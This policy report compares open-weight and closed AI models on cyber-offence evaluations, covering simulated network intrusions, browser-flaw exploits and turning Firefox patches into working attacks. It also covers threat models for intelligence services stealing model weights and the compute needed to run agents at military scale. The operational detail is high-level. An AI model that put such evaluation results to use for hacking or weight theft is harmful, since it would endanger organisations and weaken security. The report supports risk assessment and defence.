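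Distillation does not give the leader the same saving, because no teacher exists for a capability that no model has yet. The leader can distil its own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, but this does not advance the frontier. Followers also have to wait for the teacher's release, collect its answers and train on them, while the leader works on the next model. The leader can also keep its best model in-house or sell it only to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so that competitors can distil only weaker ones.

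A student can still overtake its teacher at a particular skill. Dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* compares Claude Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.1, which Z.ai allegedly distilled from it, on ten private hacking scenarios, including an account takeover at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 did better overall. This is one person's test and the distillation is unproven, but a developer could plausibly get this result by adding its own training to the teacher's answers.

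### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier on a general index that combines many benchmarks. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also measure the lag. The table compares Epoch AI's figures with those in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, both from July 2026, and adds two newer results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

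| Who measured, and on what | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, January 2023 to October 2025 | Best at each date | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | Best at each date | 4 months |
| CAISI, all skills, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, separate cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
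| UK AISI, separate cyber tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | Best tested | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

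The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule for when an open model matches a closed one. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The open model counted as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of resamples. Requiring it to have the higher score would have given a lag of six months. The three-month figure comes from a similar rule and has a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the apparent increase from three to four months may be noise.

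UK AISI's testers gave each model 70 security tasks, with five attempts at each. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could do the easiest 18, and the hardest eight usually need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every difficulty level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that February. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

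They then ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Breaking through it takes 32 steps, which they estimate would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and on average got as far as Opus 4.5. V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the best closed model even at the time. The study's headline claim is that the two open models trail by 4 to 7 months, but on this test V4-Pro was more than seven months behind.

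UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than separate tasks. The results also do not show whether a model stalled because it could not do the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. The network has no human defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers did not tune the open models, however, so the results probably understate those models' abilities slightly. The earlier lag of 6 to 10 months comes from internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, which outsiders cannot check. The comparison includes no closed models released after February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen, and it does not claim to know whether open models will repeat them on the same schedule.

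The open models were cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. For work within V4-Pro's abilities, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

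Kimi K3 came out too late for that study, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and the best closed models. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the closed models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Their estimate of its overall cyber skill is less certain than their estimates for other models because it comes from a single benchmark, the 41 browser flaws.

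### Why one lag figure misleads

Public tests can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI considered it probably the best open model for coding but found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, Opus 4.8 61 and GPT-5.5 78. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 91, 91 and 96. The gap is smaller on GPQA partly because the test has become too easy to separate good models. Developers can also train for public tests, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones.

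Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, attributes the difference to how well models generalise to new problems, a quality known in the industry as "big model smell". Clark has an interest in this explanation because Anthropic sells closed models, but the CAISI scores are consistent with it. A war would give models tasks their developers had not trained them for, so private tests are the better guide to military use.

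The gap differs by skill, and the reasons are disputed. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 did badly at hacking because of distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of such hacking. If this is right, a supplier can stop some dangerous skills from spreading by refusing to show them. But the explanation fits GLM-5.2 poorly. CAISI found that model four months behind the frontier in hacking and six months behind overall, although Graphistry had accused its developer, Z.ai, of the same kind of copying.

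Averages also hide how the gap changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning models, and agents that carry out long tasks. At the start of each era, a leading lab finds a new method and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and close the gap. Epoch AI's data fit this account. In 2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini, an early reasoning model. An average of three or four months would have understated the gap for a government that had to fight just after a jump.

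Even if open models trail closed ones by a constant time, the difference in what they can do can grow. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports measurements by Lyptus Research of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete, in hours of human work. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail by about 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks about half as long. When the best closed model can complete a three-hour task, the best open one can complete a task of an hour and a half. After four more doublings, which would take a little under two years, those lengths would be 48 hours and 24 hours. Whether the closed model's owner would then have a bigger military advantage depends on whether the ratio or the difference matters more, which probably varies by task.

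On the hacking benchmark with the 41 browser flaws, the gap between the leading American models and the best open model grew from 36 points to 44 within weeks, even though the best open model had improved a lot. In CAISI's report of 8 July, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21. In the joint evaluation two weeks later, the leading American models averaged 76 percent and Kimi K3 scored 32.

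Spending more on each task can make up for some of the lag. In the Lyptus measurements, raising GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of tasks it could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At a doubling every 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress. A state that spends five times as much on each task might therefore overcome the whole open-weight lag, if open models gain as much from a larger budget. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests that they may not.

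The relevant lag also depends on the actor. American officials may be able to use closed models before anyone else, in which case the published figures understate the lag for a rival government that relies on open weights. The figures overstate it for an armed group, which would have to rent closed models with their safeguards on. An open model months behind the frontier may already be the most useful one such a group can get.

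If the capability has a fixed threshold, open models' lag only determines when they reach it. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI published an example of an attack that doesn't require the best model. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the fix can be public before users receive the update, so an attacker can study it to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks that needed one click from the victim, for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

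None of these lags covers help with biological weapons, the clearest case of a fixed threshold. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

### What could end open releases

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer watch for misuse, ban customers or withdraw the model. Z.ai therefore took more care than usual with GLM-5.3, announcing in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how security partners tested the model before Z.ai published it. Two weeks gives a few defenders a start, but most operators of old systems need far longer.

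A government ban on open releases would have to come mainly from China, because the strongest open models are Chinese. The United States has removed its export controls on model weights, and its voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A US ban would stop only American publishers. China has reasons to let its companies continue, since open models win users abroad whom American firms would otherwise supply. It could stop allowing this if one of those models did serious damage in China, or if it came to see them as military assets.

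Commercial interest seems the more likely cause. Companies have moved both toward and away from open releases. Mark Zuckerberg called open-source AI the path forward in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next models closed and offer open versions "eventually". Alibaba has shown signs of moving the same way. Baidu went from closed to open and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that use of open models surged in the months before July because customers found the leading closed ones too expensive. This gives the open models' publishers many users but not necessarily much income. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and by July 2026 its market value was $65 billion, about 600 times as much. Its investors may eventually want it to stop releasing its best model openly.

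A single company's change of policy would make little difference, though. When CAISI tested a Moonshot model in late 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese developers were working at the open-weight frontier. On Epoch AI's index in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had 152 points and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had 150, so losing Moonshot would have set the open frontier back by at most two points. If four publishers each had an independent 50 percent chance of stopping open releases by 2030, the chance that all four would stop is about 6 percent. The real chance is higher because an order from Beijing would stop all of them at once.

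An incident such as an attack on hospitals with a downloaded model could produce that order or a similar one elsewhere. People already disagree about whether the danger justifies such an order. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with cyber skills near the frontier, though his company competes with their publishers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos has the better argument for old systems that nobody can update quickly, though Delangue probably does for a software company with engineers on call.

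Ending open releases would slow the spread of later capabilities, but actors would keep the copies they had. Whether they counted as holders would depend on their ability to field the model, and fielding one is getting easier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. A group without the hardware for Kimi K3 may therefore soon be able to run a much smaller model of similar skill, if somebody publishes one.

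## Theft of model weights by intelligence services

An actor that cannot buy, train or download the model it wants may try to steal it. Intelligence services have the most practice at such theft. A service that stole the leader's best model would match the leader on the day of the theft, and if the developer had not yet released the model, the service would have a model that no customer had. Whether its government then counts as a new holder of decisive capability depends on what it can do with the copy and for how long.

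### What a thief gets

The weights of a leading model fill a file of several terabytes. According to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), whoever copies this file gets the model's capabilities without the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars it took to train. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) says that to use the file, a thief needs only computing power and the architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. The computing power cost a single user less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many engineers have to know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

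The developer also has no control over a stolen copy. As with an open-weight model, the thief can try to train out its refusals. But the thief gets only one version of the model, while the developer keeps the next version, the training method and the engineers who know the model's quirks.

The training method is a separate and easier target. Toner describes algorithmic secrets as techniques that may take only a few sentences to write down and that researchers often carry in their heads when they change employers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that some could leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Soviet spies stole this kind of knowledge from the American atomic bomb project, but Soviet scientists still had to build their own reactors and did not test a bomb until 1949. Stolen weights would instead give the thief a finished model without the method used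 to train it.

Distillation yields less than stolen weights would, even on a large scale. Toner reports that the campaigns Anthropic alleged involved over 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cyber defence agency CISA accused six Chinese firms of similar campaigns, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Toner stresses that distillation cannot steal a whole model. It lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, so it is of little use to a state without an AI industry, while stolen weights would be useful to anyone with chips. Unlike an open release, which gives everyone the weights publicly, theft gives them to one actor, possibly without the owner noticing.

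### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone get a model's weights and asked how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They then described five security levels, each meant to stop one class. The budgets and team sizes in the table come from Dean's (2025) summary in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*.

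| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000, several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000, several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, insiders | Up to $1 million, about 10 people, several months |
| 4 | Leading state services on standard operations | Up to $10 million, about 100 people, a year |
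| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion, about 1,000 people, several years |

Level 3 calls for two independent layers of defence, level 4 for four and level 5 for eight. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible", and thought that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. At level 5, a company would have to keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers, which would need hardware that did not yet exist. It would probably also need help from national security agencies, and some of the changes could take years.

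The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed widely about the top two. Some thought that level 3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company has to cut access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The framework is therefore an average of informed opinion, and its upper levels are the least certain. RAND suspected that it had underestimated the threat, because its national security interviewees said that most operations by the best-resourced states never become public.

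### How well the companies protect their weights

Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 in December 2024 and that Google might be at level 3. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading companies could work with model weights, which makes insiders hard to guard against. By 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged the frontier companies to be broadly at level 3, which would stop criminals but not a leading state service. That rating may be too high in places, because a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, which RAND's benchmark forbids from level 2 upwards.

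These estimates come from outsiders. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but cannot promise a specific level of protection against future attackers. "Most" presumably excludes the best state intelligence services. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototypes of isolated environments to find out how much they would slow its staff, and planned to run some finished models in isolation soon.

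Anthropic aims to broadly harden its systems by July 2027. But it thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development as early as the start of 2027. It hopes to meet most of its goals before that happens. If it doesn't, there could be several months when the model is most worth stealing but its protection is unfinished.

Members of Congress have started asking AI companies for facts about model theft. In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, asking among other things whether the companies could prevent Chinese theft of their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). They also asked how many Chinese nationals had access to weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). In the autumn Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked five companies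 about every known attempt to get at their weights. He warned that Chinese theft could erase the American lead with one click, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Members of Congress had to ask for this information, which fits Toner's complaint that the government can see very little of what happens inside these companies.

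### Known and alleged thefts

The confirmed cases mostly involve things other than the weights of a frontier model:

- **OpenAI, 2023:** An attacker got into the company's internal communication channels and took information about how it develops its technology.
- **Google, 2022 and 2023:** Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, copied large amounts of confidential material while working there, much of it about Google's AI chips. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.
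- **Mercor, April 2026:** Hackers took four terabytes of data from this supplier of training material to leading American companies. Toner thinks that much of it could help to train advanced models.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's language model, which appeared online in 2023, and a Mistral model that leaked in early 2024. Both became public, and neither leak is known to have involved an intelligence service.

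The absence of a confirmed state theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and a 20 percent chance that such a theft would have become public. The lack of any confirmed theft should then lower their estimate only to about 26 percent.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. China's leading developer is about six months behind until early 2027, when China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. Dean's supplement gives the main assumptions:

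- American companies reach level 3 in 2026, which is too low to stop a top-priority Chinese operation.
- China merges its AI companies into a single national effort around the middle of 2026.
- The stolen model is good enough to speed up AI research, so a lead in such models can compound.
- Washington learns of the theft within a month. With government help, getting from level 3 to level 5 then takes about a year.

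The assumption about security fits the 2026 estimates, but the merger doesn't fit what has happened since. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counted at least seven Chinese developers of capable models in June 2026. Without a merger, the Chinese government would have to choose which company got the stolen model, or share it among several and risk a leak. The effect on research also depends on chips, because a thief with far fewer chips can run far fewer automated researchers.

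Dean also relies on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. The respondents largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most, but they also know more about it. The polls don't show whether the thief could make good use of the model.

Even in this scenario, the theft doesn't increase the number of actors with militarily decisive AI, because China was already the other main contender. The theft moves China closer to the United States and leads OpenBrain to raise its security, which makes another theft harder.

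### How many actors theft could add

RAND doesn't name the states in its top classes, but several attacks it mentions suggest likely members. Investigators or governments have attributed the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme to the United States and Israel, the break-in at Google disclosed in 2010 to China, the WannaCry ransomware to North Korea, and NotPetya, which cost more than $10 billion, to Russia. Britain and France also have strong intelligence services. Iran's are active but probably weaker. That makes eight states, and a longer list might include Australia, Canada and the Netherlands.

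Of these eight, only the United States and China have enough chips to run a frontier model throughout large armed forces. Britain, France and Israel could probably run one for their intelligence services and parts of their armed forces. Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot legally buy advanced American chips, but they might still gather enough chips to run a modest number of copies, which could be plenty for a hacking unit.

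Stolen weights become outdated as newer models are released. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so about half a year after the theft, the stolen model may be little better than one the thief could have downloaded. An unreleased model would stay ahead for a few months longer. To remain near the frontier, a thief would have to steal a new model about twice a year from companies that had improved their defences since the previous theft.

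The claim that theft adds few actors is right about China, which is already in any count that includes actors within nine months of the frontier. Under a stricter count, theft would add China only until the stolen model became outdated. China would still gain more than most thieves because its engineers could study the model and use it to improve their own. Stealing training methods may be worth more to China than stealing weights, since it could apply the methods to every later model.

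The claim is weaker for states with strong intelligence services and weak AI industries. Russia cannot expect Washington to approve its access to unrestricted models, which did far better than Kimi K3 against browser flaws. If a Russian service stole the weights of such a model, it could become much more dangerous in cyber operations for a time. Russia would still lack the chips and industry to use the model to win a conventional war against a major power.

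Suppose Russia, Iran and North Korea each have a 20 percent chance per year of stealing a frontier model, and each theft gives an advantage over open models for six months. Theft would then add an average of 0.3 holders at any given time, or 1.5 if all three succeeded every year. If the capability has a fixed threshold and companies stop publishing weights, a stolen copy stays useful indefinitely. At the same 20 percent, an average of about two of the three would have one after five years. The 20 percent is a guess, and it is probably too high for Iran.

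American allies such as Britain or France might want a stolen copy to protect themselves against another order like the one of June 2026. It would make them more independent but not more capable. If Washington found out, it could cut off the chips and updates they rely on, so the theft is not worth the risk while they can still buy access.

Better AI may also increase the number of actors able to steal model weights. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources, and proposes a national effort to reach level 5. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If that is right, smaller states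 and criminal groups could soon attempt thefts that now require a major intelligence service. Defenders will also have better AI, and the companies that own the best models can use them first.

A stolen model could also spread beyond the service that stole it, which may guard its copy less well than the developer did or share it with an ally. If a copy were posted online, it would add as many actors as an open release.

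## Computing power needed to run AI at military scale

A state that has stolen or downloaded a model can run only as many copies of it as its chips allow. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China never quite catches up even with stolen American weights, which AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* attributes to computing power. The scenario assumes this outcome, so it is not evidence that the outcome is likely. Whether a shortage of chips keeps an actor from holding militarily decisive capability depends on the task. A million copies would be useful for designing weapons, while one might be enough to break into a company.

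### How many agents a given number of chips can run

A chip can produce only so many tokens a second, and all the agents running on it share them:

agents running at once = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

If a chip produces 500 tokens a second and each agent needs 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads, each chip can run ten agents. At that rate, 10,000 chips can run 100,000 agents and 100 chips can run 1,000. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, running on 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. With that power use, 10,000 chips need 11 megawatts, about what 9,000 American homes use, and 100 chips need 110 kilowatts.

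The two speeds in the formula depend on each other. A chip works most efficiently when it computes the next token for many agents together, but each agent then waits longer for its own. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. The chip could serve about 236 users at the lower speed, but a single user at the higher speed needed more than one chip.

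Measurements can now replace the assumed figures. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test that uses recordings of agents fixing problems in public software projects, over as many as 200 steps. The testers replay the recordings on a set of chips and add agents until the chips can no longer serve them all at a fixed speed. NVIDIA reports that, running the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens a second per agent, its GB300 chips, linked in racks of 72, served 57.5 agents each, and its older H200 chips served 1.4 each.

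| Basis | Agents per chip | 100 chips | 10,000 chips | Power for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed speeds | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 11 MW |
| H200, measured | 1.4 | 140 | 14,000 | About 9 MW |
| GB300, measured | 57.5 | 5,750 | 575,000 | About 16 MW |

The benchmark counts only the power the chips draw, so the power figures for the two measured rows also use *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), which found that the chips draw 55 to 59 percent of a server's power. These figures still leave out cooling.

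The H200 is the chip that Washington agreed to sell to China. At 1.4 agents each, the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 would run 840,000 agents, about as many as 15,000 GB300s could run. This comparison probably overstates the difference between the chips, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warns that it may have room to improve. But part of the difference is real, because each agent needs chip memory for everything it has read, and older chips have less memory. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found that even between two recent chips, the one with 50 percent more memory handled more work. Counting chips by peak speed, as most national comparisons do, therefore understates the American advantage in running large numbers of agents.

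### How many AI workers the leading companies could run

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares the number of tokens OpenAI could produce per day in late 2025 with the number equivalent to a person's daily work. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models. Epoch AI estimated an output of 19 trillion tokens a day from this hardware and ChatGPT's traffic.

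A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, and at that rate OpenAI's output would equal the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. By that measure, the output equaled the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

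The median is about 15 AI workers per chip. At the end of 2025, five leading American developers each used between 615,000 H100-equivalents (SpaceXAI, which makes Grok) and 1.74 million (OpenAI). If each had used half of its chips to run models, as OpenAI roughly did, each could have run between about 5 and 13 million workers. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 chips, could have run 360,000. These workers could do only what GPT-5 could, which was far from everything a person does in a job.

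The compute forecast for *AI 2027* projects that a leading company at the end of 2027 will use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. This depends on large efficiency gains and on superintelligence arriving by then.

### Why more computing time favours large data centres

These estimates hold the quality of the work fixed, but a model often does better if it can compute for longer before it answers. Researchers call this inference scaling. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning, check it and try another approach. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points to the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 model on a hard mathematics exam.

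The philosopher Toby Ord works out how this affects the number of copies in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). If the best results take 100 times as much computing per task, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. In the example with ten agents per chip, the owner of 10,000 chips could then run 1,000 agents at the highest quality. The owner of 100 chips could run either ten agents of that quality or 1,000 ordinary ones.

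In the Lyptus hacking tests, using five times as many tokens was worth about ten months of progress. At that rate, using a hundred times as many would be worth about 29 months. The rate probably would not hold that far, since Ord notes that the gains often level off after compute per task has grown by a few factors of ten. He expects the largest gains on tasks whose answers can be checked, such as some programming and mathematics, and on tasks that take people a long time. Finding software flaws fits that description well, but predicting an enemy commander's next move fits it poorly because nobody can check the prediction until the commander acts.

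Ord concludes that inference scaling makes stolen and open weights somewhat less valuable, because whoever has them still has to pay for the computing. This applies when developers use the extra computing to answer customers' queries. They can also have a model work on problems for a long time and train the next model on the results, as OpenAI may have done with o1's answers to train o3. The improvement is then in the weights, so a thief gets it without paying for the computing that produced it. Since post-training now takes a large share of leading developers' compute, a good part of the gain probably reaches anyone who copies the model.

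Lennart Heim, who wrote the paper on compute efficiency with Pilz, thinks total computing power matters more than how the best models rank. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he expected Chinese models to match American ones that year but the United States to keep far more chips. The Chinese models' lag of about seven months suggests he was too optimistic about them, but it does not weaken his point about chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, he said that a Chinese lab could still find enough chips to train a competitive model, and that the more important question might be whether China had enough to serve many users at once. An army that gave every staff officer a team of AI agents would also need enough chips to run them all at once.

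### Which military uses need many chips

Weapons research needs the most computing power, since a state that wants to defeat a major power has to out-research a rival that is also using AI. If each task took 100 times the usual computing power, Jupiter could run 3,600 workers instead of 360,000, and OpenAI 130,000 instead of 13 million. Running the AI researchers may also take less computing power than the experiments they carry out. In the *AI 2027* forecast, the researchers use 6 percent of the leading company's compute and their experiments use 35 percent. Those are experiments on AI, whereas a programme to design missiles or sensors would use its computing power for simulations.

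Computing power limits how many actors can run AI at military scale. The United States has enough and China might, though its chips are fewer and mostly older. The other six members of the G7 together had about a fourteenth of the American total in 2025, so they would need to pool their chips and build most of the capacity they have planned.

Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts 10 million phone calls a day, and a model writes 500 tokens of notes on each transcript. At 500 tokens a second per chip, the notes take about 116 chips. Suppose also that one call in a hundred deserves a closer look, and an agent writes a million tokens while checking each one against other records. Those 100,000 investigations take about 2,300 chips, twenty times as many as the notes.

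Japan's main public AI supercomputer, with about 6,000 chips, could do all of this with less than half its capacity. Germany, India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have or have ordered more chips than that. So a lack of computing power would keep out armed groups and poor states, but hardly any of the middle powers usually listed as candidates. Analyzing satellite images would take more computing power than analyzing phone calls, and an agency with more chips could look closely at more of what it collects.

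Planning during a battle takes more computing power because agents must work faster to meet a deadline. In ten minutes, an agent running at 25 tokens a second writes 15,000 tokens, and one running at 260 writes 156,000. On SemiAnalysis's figures, the faster agent uses about 300 times as large a share of a chip. A side with a large data centre could let its planners do ten times as much reasoning before the same deadline, as long as its communications survived. This would matter most between two armed forces with similar weapons. The need for computing power limits who could beat the United States or China, but a regional power might still have far more of it than its neighbour.

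**A single cyber operation** needs very little computing power. A run of UK AISI's simulated network attack cost at most about $85. Kimi K3 got through the network once in ten attempts. If each new attempt had the same chance, 22 attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success and cost less than $1,900 in total. Defenders of a real network would notice some of the failures, so an attacker could not count on 22 tries.

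Running AI on a small scale wastes energy, but too little to matter much to an attacker. *Where Does the Energy Go?* measured a single coding agent that used about 63 times as much energy per token as a busy server, partly because no other work shared its chips, yet the whole task took only 0.8 kilowatt-hours. An attacker without chips could rent them, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading companies, some of it probably running open-weight models. Computing power therefore does not limit the number of actors who can attempt one operation.

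Computing power limits how many actors can attack a whole country at once. If an attacker made 22 attempts on each of 5,000 organisations, at 100 million tokens per attempt, the campaign would use 11 trillion tokens. At 500 tokens a second per chip, this would take 25 days with 10,000 chips and seven years with 100. Both times are overestimates, because much of what an agent processes is text it has already read, which takes little computing power to process again, but the ratio between them would be about the same. Damage on the scale of a lost war would come mostly from campaigns like this.

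**Help with a biological or chemical weapon.** Ord makes an exception for actors who need a few very good answers rather than to run a model at scale. Inference scaling helps them because a group could let a weaker open model compute for much longer to match a better one. The computing power would cost little compared with the laboratory. A count of the actors who could get this help should therefore ignore the size of their data centres.

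A drone that has to work when the enemy jams its radio link needs its model on board. The model has to be small, because the drone's battery could not power a data-centre chip for long. Each drone carries its own processor, so the formula above does not apply. An actor can train the small model with temporary use of a data centre, or adapt a published model. The number of drones it can send depends on how many it can build, so inference compute does not limit the count here either.

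### Whether falling prices remove the limit

Critics of chip-based forecasts point out that running a model gets cheaper very quickly, so an actor with too few chips today might have enough in a year or two. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference TCO & Architecture Analysis*, report that early samples of NVIDIA's newest system do five times as much work per dollar as the previous-generation GB200 system. Models themselves are also getting cheaper to run. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), published by a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that open models reduce the compute China needs to use AI well, so its factories can keep producing valuable industrial data without the most advanced chips.

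The critics are right about jobs of a fixed size. If the cost of running an agent fell fivefold a year, the intelligence agency that needed about 2,400 chips could do the same work after two years for the cost of fewer than 100 of them. A small state or a rich armed group could afford that. Not everyone would get the full savings, though. American rules still bar China from buying NVIDIA's newest chips, so it would get the savings from better software and smaller models but not those from better hardware.

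Cheaper computing makes much less difference in contests between major powers, because the leader's costs fall too, as they do in training. The leader would also find uses for the extra capacity. The investor Tunguz says, based on figures OpenAI published in September 2026, that a 40-fold rise in spending on computing produced only three times as many hours of work. This is a second-hand interpretation of one company's own figures, but it fits the pattern in which each improvement costs several times as much as the one before.

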